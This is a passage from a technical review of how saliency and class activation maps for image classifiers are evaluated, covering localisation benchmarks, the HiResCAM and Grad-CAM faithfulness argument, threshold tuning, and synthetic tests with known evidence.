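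Earlier work showed that pixels near the centre of a receptive field have the most influence, and that influence falls off towards the edges in a bell curve. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore proposes spreading each cell's value over the image in that shape instead of stretching the grid. This gives a more realistic idea of the area involved, but the same curve applies to every image, so it can't show whether the duck or the water mattered in a particular one.

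Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test this dependence directly. They study classifiers that compare each cell of the last feature grid with stored *prototypes*, which are reference patterns from the training data. The user sees a box around the area that best matches a prototype. If $f(x)$ is the feature grid for image $x$ and $\mathrm{sim}(p_i, f(x))$ is the map of its similarity to prototype $p_i$, Sacha and colleagues define spatial misalignment as

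$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}} \left\lVert \mathrm{sim}(p_i, f(x)) - \mathrm{sim}(p_i, f(\bar{x})) \right\rVert$$

Here $\bar{x}$ can be any version of the image with changes only outside the highlighted region, which is the top 10% of the similarity map. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside that region affects the match.

Trying every possible change is impractical, so Sacha and colleagues use gradients to search for changes outside the box that weaken the match. They then measure how far the box moves and how much the match weakens. In one example, the prototype's strongest match falls by 75%, although no pixel inside the box changes. Such a box could lie entirely on the bird and score well in a localisation test. But because the changes are chosen to weaken the match, the result shows that the surroundings can affect it, not how much they contributed to it in the original photograph.

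The problem is smaller in networks with small receptive fields, such as the bird classifier that Saralajew and colleagues audited.

### One box for several questions

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that a person looking at a heatmap may be asking any of several questions. For a picture of a husky, these include "Why husky?", "Why dog?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" They observe that fur texture might help to distinguish huskies from Shih-tzus but not dogs from cats.

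An invented map with two cells shows why overlap with a box cannot distinguish these questions. The dog's body contributes 3 to the score for "husky" and its face contributes 2. For "Shih-tzu", the body contributes 3 and the face 0. The map for "Why husky?" is therefore brightest on the body. The map for "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" subtracts the Shih-tzu values from the husky values, which leaves 0 on the body and 2 on the face. Both maps lie wholly inside the box around the dog, so both have an energy proportion of 1. But anyone who used the first map to answer the second question would conclude that the body mattered most, when it made no difference between the two breeds. Kim and colleagues show the same thing with a real picture of an Afghan hound. CALM produces separate maps for the breed, all dog breeds together, and Afghan hound as opposed to gazelle hound.

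The same objection applies to ordinary insertion and deletion tests, which track only one class's probability. Elisha and colleagues adapt these tests to other questions. For example, to test a map that contrasts two breeds, they remove its highest-ranked regions and record the difference between the two breeds' probabilities. A box around the whole dog can't be adapted this way because it is the same for every question.

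### How averaging and normalisation can change a map

The calculation behind a map can itself move the map onto the object. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace one such error to the step in which Grad-CAM averages gradients. They consider networks that feed the last feature maps $A^k$ straight into one layer of weights, without pooling. The score for class $c$ then has a separate weight for each feature map at each position, plus a constant $b_c$:

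$$s_c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is the weight $w^c_{k,ij}$. Grad-CAM averages these weights over all positions before it multiplies them by the feature map, which discards the information about where the network gave the feature a high or low weight. The alternative proposed by Draelos and Carin, HiResCAM, multiplies at each position first:

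$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

Its values add up to the class score minus the constant. The difference matters in an invented case with one feature map and four cells:

| | Duck, left | Duck, right | Water, left | Water, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight for "duck" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

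The whole score of 8 comes from one water cell, as HiResCAM shows. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the feature map. The peak and 75% of the map's total value are on the duck. This is the case from the first table in which a classifier uses only context and an unfaithful map still scores well on localisation.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 1,449 validation images from PASCAL VOC 2012, using two networks that end in a single layer without pooling. They measured IoU against outlines of the objects, using the best threshold for each method, network and class. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 31.8% on one network and 29.4% on the other, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. They also showed workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class and collected 3,750 answers about the maps' size, shape and focus. In 18 of the 20 classes, workers more often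 judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object.

Grad-CAM's advantage in IoU is small, especially on the second network, where HiResCAM did better in 9 of the 20 classes. Still, Grad-CAM's lower faithfulness did not reduce its overlap. Draelos and Carin also report that in every class Grad-CAM's maps differ from the locations the networks used, while HiResCAM's error is always zero. For these networks, HiResCAM is the same calculation as the reference, so its zero error is not an experimental finding.

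Grad-CAM's averaging can also move a map away from the regions the classifier used. For two lung abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM indicated that the classifier had used the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. This argument does not apply to every network. Standard ResNet and DenseNet models end in global average pooling, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both produce the same map as CAM. For networks that end in several layers of weights, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to give a faithful explanation.

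Normalisation causes a different problem. Kim and colleagues note that adding the same constant to the maps of all classes leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The CAM can still change. In the earlier duck picture, the map's values were 4 and 0 on the duck and 1 and 1 on the water, so a threshold of 40% of the maximum keeps only the beak. Adding 2 everywhere gives 6, 2, 3 and 3, and the same 40% threshold now keeps the beak and both water cells. When maps are divided by their maximum, two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore have different localisation scores. Min-max normalisation removes this particular problem.

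### If the classifier does use the object

A defender of box overlap could reply that it becomes informative once other experiments, such as removing objects and backgrounds, have shown that only the objects matter to the classifier. A low score on the pointing game or the energy proportion would then indicate a bad map, as it does under the assumption that Li and colleagues make. A low IoU would not, because a faithful map of a small part of the object would also score badly.

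A high score is less useful, because its value depends on how often unfaithful maps also score well. By Bayes' rule, a hit in the pointing game multiplies the odds that a map is faithful by the hit rate of faithful maps divided by that of unfaithful ones. Suppose that faithful maps always hit and unfaithful maps always point at the centre of the picture. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the centre hit 69.5% of the time on VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, so one hit would multiply the odds by about 1.4 on VOC 2007 and 3.6 on COCO. A long run of hits would rule out a map that only points at the centre.

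But a long run of hits could not rule out a method that finds the main object in each picture regardless of what evidence the classifier used. Such a method hits as often as a faithful one, so the ratio is 1 however many images the researchers test. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network behaved much like this in its early training runs.

*READ* (2026), which evaluates score maps for video classifiers, takes some precautions against these alternatives. Its localisation tests include controls that do not depend on a video's content. One reason it gives for evaluating localisation alongside faithfulness is that annotated objects tend to appear near the centre. It also tests whether the maps change when the model's weights are randomised, and they changed substantially for every method it compared. This test can detect a map that does not depend on the model at all, but a map can depend on the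 weights and still misrepresent the evidence the model used.

The premise of the reply is also hard to establish fully. An experiment on many images may show that a classifier usually relies on the object without showing that it did so in a particular image. A classifier might also use the dog to recognise dogs in general but use snow to choose "husky" over other breeds. If the premise were established, an auditor who wanted to know only whether the classifier uses the object would not need a localisation score.

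Draelos and Carin reject IoU as a test of explanations, but argue that if a method is provably faithful, its IoU can be used to evaluate the model. Requiring faithfulness removes the right-hand column of the table, and the two remaining cases have different scores. They take HiResCAM's low IoU on their two networks as a sign that the networks made some use of background and co-occurring objects. But a classifier that uses only small parts of objects would also have a low IoU, and they observe that classifiers tend to focus on such parts. The share of the map's value that lies on the object would be a better measure, because a small map would not lower it. Even then, a cell over the duck may get its value from the water beside it.

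## Re-running the localisation benchmarks with equal access to box labels

A localisation score depends on the classifier, the map and how researchers chose the method's settings. In principle, weakly supervised localisation needs human-drawn boxes only for the final test, but researchers have often also used them to choose each method's extraction threshold and other settings. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) gave six methods the same number of boxes for choosing settings and found almost none of the progress that had been reported since CAM. Choe and colleagues later extended the study in a journal paper, with revised metrics and further experiments.

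### The reported gains and where box labels entered

The best published localisation accuracy on CUB's bird photographs had risen from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3%, and on ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%. These are top-1 figures, so the classifier also had to name the object correctly. Figures that ignore the predicted label had risen too. On ImageNet with GoogLeNet, the published scores rose from 58.7% in 2016 to 60.6% in 2017 and 63.0% in 2018.

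The five later methods in the comparison are all meant to make the classifier use more of an object than its most distinctive part. Hide-and-Seek hides random squares of the training images. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels. ACoL adds a second classification branch and erases from it the regions that the first branch scored highest. ADL drops high-scoring regions inside a single network. SPG trains extra branches on rough foreground masks that the network itself produces.

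Each method adds settings, such as how much to erase, and there was no common rule for choosing them. The extraction threshold was 20% of the map's maximum for CAM and 15% for CutMix. SPG's developers chose it by searching a grid of values, and Hide-and-Seek's developers by "observing a few qualitative results". For the other settings, the papers on Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL compared several values by their scores on the test images. Anyone who picks a value from such a comparison has used the test boxes, even though the network never trained on them.

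Box labels can also affect when training stops. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, plotted localisation and classification accuracy during training on CUB. Localisation peaked early and then declined while classification was still improving. A researcher with box labels can keep the network from the early peak, but one with only class labels would probably keep a later version that localises worse.

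A method's reported score depends on how many settings were tried, as well as on access to box labels. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores are normally distributed across its settings with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of 5 random settings scores 5.8 points above the mean, and the best of 30 scores 10.2 points above it. A laboratory that tried 30 settings could therefore report a gain of more than 4 points over one that tried 5, even though its method is no better.

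### Three sets of images and 30 trials

Choe and colleagues divided each dataset into three sets that share no images. Methods train on the first set, which has only class labels. The second set has boxes or object outlines, and researchers may use it however they like, including to choose settings. They may use the third set only to compute the final score.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Boxes or outlines available | Final test |
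|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 1.2 million | 10,000 | original validation images |
| CUB | 5,994 | 1,000 | 5,794 |
| OpenImages, 100 classes | 29,819 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

For ImageNet, they drew 18,532 new boxes on a more recent collection of photographs, and for CUB, they collected and annotated about five new pictures of each species. They also added OpenImages, a large collection of photographs with object outlines, because nobody had yet tuned a localisation method to it.

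They tested every method on three networks, VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they trained with 30 random settings and kept the one that localised best on the second set. They drew the settings from the widest workable range of values so that their experience would not favour any method. To save time on ImageNet, they searched with a tenth of the training images, after checking that this ranked settings in much the same order as the full set did. The whole search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

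The threshold needed separate treatment. If $\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$ is the localisation accuracy at extraction threshold $\tau$ and required IoU $\delta$, their main measure for ImageNet and CUB takes the best value over all thresholds, with $\delta = 0.5$:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_{\tau}\,\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$$

A method gets one threshold for the whole test set and can't adjust it for each image. With these invented figures, the choice of threshold creates a gain:

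| Threshold | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 57% |

If both methods use a threshold of 0.2, method B is ahead by 7 points, but MaxBoxAcc is 63% for both. Choe and colleagues found a similar pattern in real maps. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread their scores over more of a duck's body than CAM did, but at each method's best threshold their boxes were not much better than CAM's.

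OpenImages has outlines, so its measure works on pixels. At each threshold, precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the threshold selects. Pixel average precision combines them over a series of thresholds $\tau_l$:

$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\big(\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

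They also scored two baselines. The *centre baseline* uses the same map for every picture, brightest in the middle and fading evenly in all directions. The threshold affects only the size of the central region, so MaxBoxAcc scores this baseline at the best single box size for the dataset. The *few-shot baseline* uses the second set for training instead of for choosing settings. Its network learns directly from those boxes and outlines to separate object pixels from background pixels.

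### The 2020 results

The table gives averages over the three networks. Rows with a plus or minus sign show the difference from CAM in percentage points.

| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
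| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Centre baseline | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

The three centre figures average 52.7, slightly more than the published mean. Hide-and-Seek had the largest overall gain over CAM, at 0.2 points. ADL, which had set the published records of 62.3% and 48.7%, scored slightly below CAM. Some combinations showed larger differences. Hide-and-Seek beat CAM by 5.2 points on CUB with VGG, but trailed it by 4.4 points on the same photographs with InceptionV3. The overall mean also combines box accuracy with pixel precision, so it is only a rough summary.

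The few-shot baseline beat CAM by almost 12 points with no more box labels than the other methods had used for tuning. Every picture in CUB contains a bird, so even one annotated picture per species gives the network 200 birds to learn from, which helps explain the baseline's 92.0% on that dataset. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it needed 8 to 10 annotated pictures per class to overtake CAM. Choe and colleagues concluded that people with a few boxes should probably train on them instead of using them to choose settings.

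The 30 trials also show how much the scores depended on tuning. On CUB, 66% of random settings did worse than the centre baseline. Choe and colleagues suggest that, because all the images contain birds, a network learns only the parts that distinguish one species from another. If so, some of the maps that scored below the baseline may have been faithful. ACoL and ADL were among the most sensitive methods, with standard deviations of 11.9 and 9.8 points on CUB. Their designers had introduced erasing to improve CAM, but it mostly lowered the score, and the best results came from settings that erased little.

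### Changes in the journal version

Choe and colleagues originally evaluated each network at the point in training where it localised best on the second set. After the conference had accepted their paper, they recommended using the network from the end of training instead, because localisation scores fluctuate a lot early in training and they had come to regard those peaks as noise.

In the journal version, Choe and colleagues follow that recommendation and use the revised box measure on ImageNet. For the birds, they replace boxes with outlines and score by pixel average precision, now averaged so that each class counts equally. A segmentation model drew the outlines on the 1,000 new bird pictures, and its outlines agreed closely with human ones on the test images. Choe and colleagues also now set aside a fifth of the few-shot baseline's annotated images for choosing its settings.

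All the later methods scored below CAM's overall mean of 64.5%, by between 0.5 points (CutMix) and 3.7 points (ACoL). The few-shot baseline scored 72.3% and the centre baseline 50.5%. When Choe and colleagues divided maps by their maximum instead of using min-max normalisation, CutMix scored 0.2 points above CAM. The gains of several points reported in the original papers did not appear with either normalisation.

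### Better classifiers did not localise better

The journal version also reports how often the same networks named the object correctly. The figures below are overall means.

| Method | Localisation (%) | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| CutMix | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| SPG | 63.6 | 65.3 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| ADL | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| ACoL | 60.8 | 69.6 |

Hide-and-Seek and ACoL produced the two best classifiers, but ACoL had the worst localisation. In one case, VGG on CUB, Hide-and-Seek raised classification accuracy from 50.1% to 75.9% but lowered the localisation score by 4.2 points. Better classification can therefore raise a top-1 localisation score even when the maps have become worse. Choe and colleagues think this explains part of the published progress. However, they chose the settings for localisation, so the classification figures don't show the best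 each method can do.

These results are also a problem for anyone who treats a good box score as a sign that a classifier has learned the right thing. ACoL's networks classified more objects correctly than CAM's, but anyone judging them by their boxes would have trusted them less.

### Explanation methods scored as object finders

Choe and colleagues then scored several methods for explaining classifiers. The plain gradient measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. SmoothGrad averages either kind of map over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients averages it over a series of images that fade from the original to black. All of these methods used the same trained networks as CAM, so any difference in score came from the maps, not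 the classifiers.

| Method, on OpenImages | Mean pixel average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| CAM | 60.5 |
| Integrated gradients, plain | 57.5 |
| Plain gradient | 54.8 |
| Integrated gradients, guided | 54.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 54.2 |
| Centre baseline | 46.7 |
| SmoothGrad, guided | 44.9 |
| SmoothGrad, plain | 44.4 |

Both versions of SmoothGrad scored below the centre baseline on average. That doesn't make SmoothGrad a poor explanation, because the evidence the classifiers actually used was unknown. Localisation scores may also overstate how faithful a method is, since guided backpropagation mostly traces edges but scored only 0.6 points below the plain gradient.

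Box and outline labels also affected these scores. Gradient maps are speckled, so Choe and colleagues blurred them. They tried several blur widths on the annotated second set and chose a wide one because it improved localisation. A blur spreads each pixel's value over neighbouring pixels, whether or not the classifier used those neighbours.

### Choosing the threshold without the test boxes

A weakness of MaxBoxAcc is that it chooses the best threshold by checking the test boxes, which the protocol forbids using for any other choice. Murtaza and colleagues object that new photographs have no boxes to check, so the score overestimates what a method would achieve in practice. They also object to the annotated second set, because someone with thousands of boxes would not need a method that works without them.

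To measure the effect, they re-ran eight methods and chose the settings and threshold in different ways. The table shows their results for CAM with ResNet-50. *Pseudo-boxes* are boxes that another program drew on the second set. They used three such programs: CLIP, a model trained on captioned images; a region proposal network trained on human-drawn boxes in other datasets; and Selective Search, which merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training.

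| Information for choosing settings | Information for choosing the threshold | CUB (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human boxes, second set | Human boxes, test set | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| Human boxes, second set | Human boxes, second set | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Region proposal network | Region proposal network | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| CLIP | CLIP | 68.0 | 63.9 |
| Selective Search | Selective Search | 22.8 | 45.9 |
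| Classification accuracy | The map's own values | 29.4 | 46.8 |

The last row uses no boxes. For each map, Otsu's method, a standard procedure, picks the threshold that divides the values into two groups with as little variation as possible within each.

Choosing the threshold on the second set instead of the test set lowered CAM's score by only 1.2 points on CUB and 0.2 on ImageNet. The objection is therefore right in principle but makes little difference to CAM's score. The choice of set can still change the ranking of methods with similar scores. On CUB, ADL was the best of the four older ResNet-50 methods, at 75.8%, when the threshold was chosen using test boxes. It fell to 72.7%, behind Hide-and-Seek and ACoL, when the threshold was chosen using boxes from the second set.

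Removing all the boxes had a much larger effect. CAM lost more than half its score on CUB, and on both datasets it fell below what Choe and colleagues reported for the centre baseline (although that baseline had the advantage of a box size fitted to the test boxes). The last row changes how both the settings and the threshold were chosen, so the loss doesn't come from the threshold alone. But the threshold seems to matter a great deal. With the settings chosen using Selective Search, CAM scored 61.2% on CUB when the threshold was chosen using test boxes, and 22.8% when it was also chosen using Selective Search.

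CAM can usually find the object without box labels. Murtaza and colleagues tested it on a classifier trained to convergence on class labels alone. The peak of the map lay inside the human-drawn box on 98.0% of CUB's test images and 89.0% of ImageNet's. The box labels probably add information about how far the object extends around the peak. Very rough boxes are enough for choosing when to stop training. In a separate experiment, Murtaza and colleagues distorted the human-drawn boxes at ten levels of noise, and the networks they selected with the distorted boxes localised about as well as those selected with the original ones.

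Pseudo-boxes avoid new annotation, but they still contain human information about where objects are, because the region proposal network learned from human-drawn boxes in other datasets. Murtaza and colleagues also used the peak of a classifier's CAM to choose a box from the network's proposals. This is reasonable for finding objects, but using these boxes to test whether a CAM is a good explanation would be circular.

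Their results also qualify the conclusion that nothing had improved since CAM. With ResNet-50 on CUB, and at least 180 combinations of settings per method, Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL all beat CAM by 3 to 6 points, though on ImageNet only ADL was clearly ahead. The newest method they tested, SAT from 2023, scored 90.9% on CUB and 69.5% on ImageNet with boxes from the second set. Without boxes it scored 70.2% and 66.2%, so it depended on them much less than CAM did, especially on ImageNet. But SAT runs on a vision transformer and CAM on ResNet-50, so the difference may be due partly or wholly to the network.

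Using a 0.5 IoU threshold can also change a ranking. On ImageNet, CAM had a larger share of boxes over the threshold than Hide-and-Seek (64.1% against 63.8%), but Hide-and-Seek had the higher average IoU (58.5% against 57.9%). Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting average IoU.

### A fixed threshold in 2025

Some recent work still fixes the threshold. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) describes a method for producing maps that cover whole objects and have sharp edges. The method adds up the positive gradients from several layers of the classifier, then uses the classifier's features to group similar positions into regions and gives each position its region's average value.

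For localisation on ImageNet, they drew boxes at 35% of each map's maximum and gave no reason for that threshold. The top-1 score with VGG16 was 51.7%, compared with 47.2% for LayerCAM, 45.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 43.6% for Grad-CAM, all gradient-based variants of CAM. The three comparison scores came from earlier papers, which may have used different thresholds.

Cai and Abhayaratne addressed the problem in a second comparison, which averages each method's score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Region-CAM averaged 35.5%, Grad-CAM++ 28.9%, LayerCAM 27.3% and Grad-CAM 26.6%. They also report that Region-CAM led at every threshold, which makes it unlikely that the 35% threshold was a lucky choice. But the average is also biased, because it counts thresholds that nobody would use and favours maps whose boxes barely change as the threshold moves. LayerCAM was ahead of Grad-CAM++ in the first comparison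 and behind it in the second.

Cai and Abhayaratne also used human outlines to choose other settings for Region-CAM. They compared numbers of feature groups and choices of layers by how well the resulting maps matched object outlines in PASCAL VOC's training images. Ten groups worked best, with an average IoU of 60.1%, compared with 58.2% for 25 groups. Plain CAM scored 46.5% on those images, so tuning the number of groups explains only a small part of the improvement. But the improvement is in matching outlines, and Region-CAM achieves it by assuming that similar neighbouring positions should have the same value, whereas a classifier might depend on one spot in such a region and ignore the rest.

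They acknowledge that this goal differs from explanation. They say that methods designed to show faithfully what a classifier used may highlight background or other objects, which doesn't help someone who wants complete outlines. They therefore ran a separate occlusion test, in which they covered the parts of each image where the map exceeded 85% of its maximum and measured how often VGG16 still chose the right label.

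| Method | Top-1 localisation (%) | Accuracy after occlusion (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Region-CAM | 51.7 | 57.2 |
| LayerCAM | 47.2 | 68.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4 | 65.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.6 | 62.5 |

The classifier's accuracy was 70.0% without occlusion. Region-CAM did best on both tests, but the other three methods ranked in reverse order from one test to the other. LayerCAM had the best boxes of the three, but covering its highest-scoring areas hardly affected the classifier. This may be partly because those areas are small. Cai and Abhayaratne observe that only a few points in a LayerCAM map keep high values, whereas Region-CAM gives whole regions the same value, so the 85% rule probably covers more of the image for Region-CAM. A fairer test would cover an equally large area for every method.

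### What tuning with boxes does to an explanation score

Tuning settings with box labels can raise the localisation score in two ways. Changing the threshold, normalisation or blur leaves the classifier unchanged, so any extra agreement with the boxes comes from the annotators' information. The erasing rate, the learning rate and the point at which training stops affect the classifier itself, so choosing them by box score selects a classifier whose maps happen to fit the boxes. That classifier may rely on more of the object, or its maps may just have a shape that matches the boxes better.

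The re-evaluations by Choe and colleagues cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they compared maps only with boxes and outlines. Choe and colleagues never covered part of an image to see whether the output changed, and they did not claim to have measured faithfulness. Giving every method the same boxes makes the comparison between methods fairer, but every score still depends on information from the annotators. A method's failure to beat CAM also does not mean that its maps are less faithful.

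The few-shot baseline had the highest overall mean localisation score in both versions of the study, but its maps don't explain any classifier's decision. The network that produces them learned only to separate objects from backgrounds, and it never assigns a class label.

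## Tests on models whose evidence is known in advance

When a map misses the object in a photograph, either the map is wrong about what the classifier used or the classifier used something other than the object. Researchers can tell these apart if they control the evidence themselves. For example, they can train a classifier on pictures in which only a small white square predicts the label, then confirm that its output changes when the square is added or removed. A faithful map of this classifier marks only the square, even if the label is "duck". Researchers can still use an overlap score, but they now compare the map with the region the model uses rather than the region an annotator would have drawn.

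Planting a feature in the data gives a valid test only if the model uses that feature. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. A test of faithfulness needs the second kind. The two can differ because different models can fit the same data equally well using different features. For that reason, *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models. Most other experiments train a network in the usual way and either check what it learned or cut some of its connections so that part of the image can't affect the output.

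### Letters and boxes

A classifier may recognise a baseball bat from the bat, or from a hitter and a glove nearby. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) uses this example to criticise the standard localisation tests, which require a saliency map to mark the bat in both cases. Its benchmark, SMERF, replaces the photograph with a black image of 64 × 64 pixels that can contain a white letter (A or B), a large box (10 × 10) and a small box (4 × 4) in random positions. The letter stands for the bat, and the boxes stand for the hitter and the glove.

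They trained networks on seven labelling rules. They call a model's reasoning *simple* if it relies on one region of the image and *complex* if it relies on several. The table shows four of the rules; the other three are variations on the last one.

| Reasoning | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple, box only | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple, letter only | 0 for A, 1 for B |
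| Complex, both boxes | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex, conditional | With the small box: 1 if the large box is also present, otherwise 0. Without the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B |

The letter can be A, B or missing, and each of the two boxes can be present or missing, which gives 12 kinds of image. After training, Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every kind its rule covers. If a network trained on the "both boxes" rule answers 1 whenever both boxes are present and 0 otherwise, whatever the letter, its answer must depend on the boxes and not the letter. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on these tests.

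The check identifies the objects that matter, but some rules also depend on an object's absence. Under the conditional rule, an image with only the small box gets the label 0 because the large box is missing. Kim and colleagues expect the map to mark the small box in such an image, since no map can mark a box that isn't in the picture.

They first scored maps by IoU, then switched to the share of the map's total value that falls on the relevant objects, which is the same calculation as the energy-based pointing game. They also measured the share that falls on irrelevant objects. A map succeeds if the relevant share is above 0.5 and fails if the irrelevant share is larger than the relevant share. In an invented example, 30% of a map's value falls on the large box, 25% on the small box, 30% on the letter and 15% on the background. If the network needs both boxes, the relevant share is 55% and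 the map succeeds. If it needs only the large box, the same map fails because the relevant share is 30% and the irrelevant share is 55%.

Kim and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and ten other methods. With simple reasoning, most methods had an average relevant share above 0.5, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and an older, related method did not. Scores also fell when the image contained more objects, even if the network ignored them. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, was the only method that succeeded under both simple rules on every kind of image containing both relevant and irrelevant objects.

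Every method's average fell with complex reasoning. The averages for integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT stayed just above 0.5, while Grad-CAM's fell by more. No method reached 0.5 when measured by IoU. Results also differed greatly between kinds of image, which the averages don't show. Under one conditional rule, most methods succeeded when only the small box was present, but all failed when the large box was present, alone or with the small one.

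Integrated gradients, one of the best methods in the comparison, produced maps that highlighted nearly every object in the image under every rule. A user who saw a highlighted box could not tell whether the network had used it, and a localisation test that expected the map to mark the box would count the map as correct either way.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

SMERF's networks can use the whole image, so researchers have to infer from the networks' answers which parts they use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, removed that uncertainty for part of the image. They modified VGG16, an older network whose last feature maps feed into several layers of weights. In the first of those layers, they fixed all the weights for the bottom 9 of the feature maps' 14 rows at zero.

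The top five rows still have receptive fields that extend well below them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked backwards through the layers and found that only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, can't affect the output. They call this area the dead zone. After training on ImageNet, the network still named the right class for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut.

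They made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. For the first set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal stacked on another. If $\Lambda$ is the map, the score is

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

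where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. A faithful map would score 0. A uniform map would score the square root of 0.24, or about 49%.

| Method | Joined photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
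| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM gave the dead zone a score above zero. Because the scores use squares, they look larger than ordinary shares would. Grad-CAM's 22.7%, for example, corresponds to about 5% of the map's squared values. But the correct score is exactly zero, and an annotator would draw a box around the lower animal too, so a localisation test would count the error as correct.

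The cause is the one that Draelos and Carin identified: most of these methods give a whole feature map a single weight, including the parts that later layers ignore. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about Grad-CAM for a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer and one layer of weights, in which the lower half of the feature maps is cut off. For a cell whose image patch is $\mathbf{m}$, the expected value of the map is

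$$\mathbb{E}[GC_{ij}] \geq \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\lVert \mathbf{m}\rVert_2$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the unused half. Before training, a cell's weighted total is as likely to be negative as positive, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM doesn't give zero to unused regions, but the experiment is better evidence of how much value they get after training.

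HiResCAM scores 0 because it multiplies weights and features position by position. However, its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% was dead. The network could use the 37% in between through the receptive fields of higher cells. A test that measures only the dead zone can't detect this kind of omission.

### Grids and mosaics

Other researchers don't change the network's training and instead build the test image from several photographs. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. The score is the share of the map's positive value that falls on the two target photographs. As *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains, this assumes that evidence for a class is more common in photographs with that label.

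The *grid pointing game* is similar but uses each class only once per grid. The score for a class is the share of its map's positive value that falls on the one photograph of that class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) used 2 × 2 grids and only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

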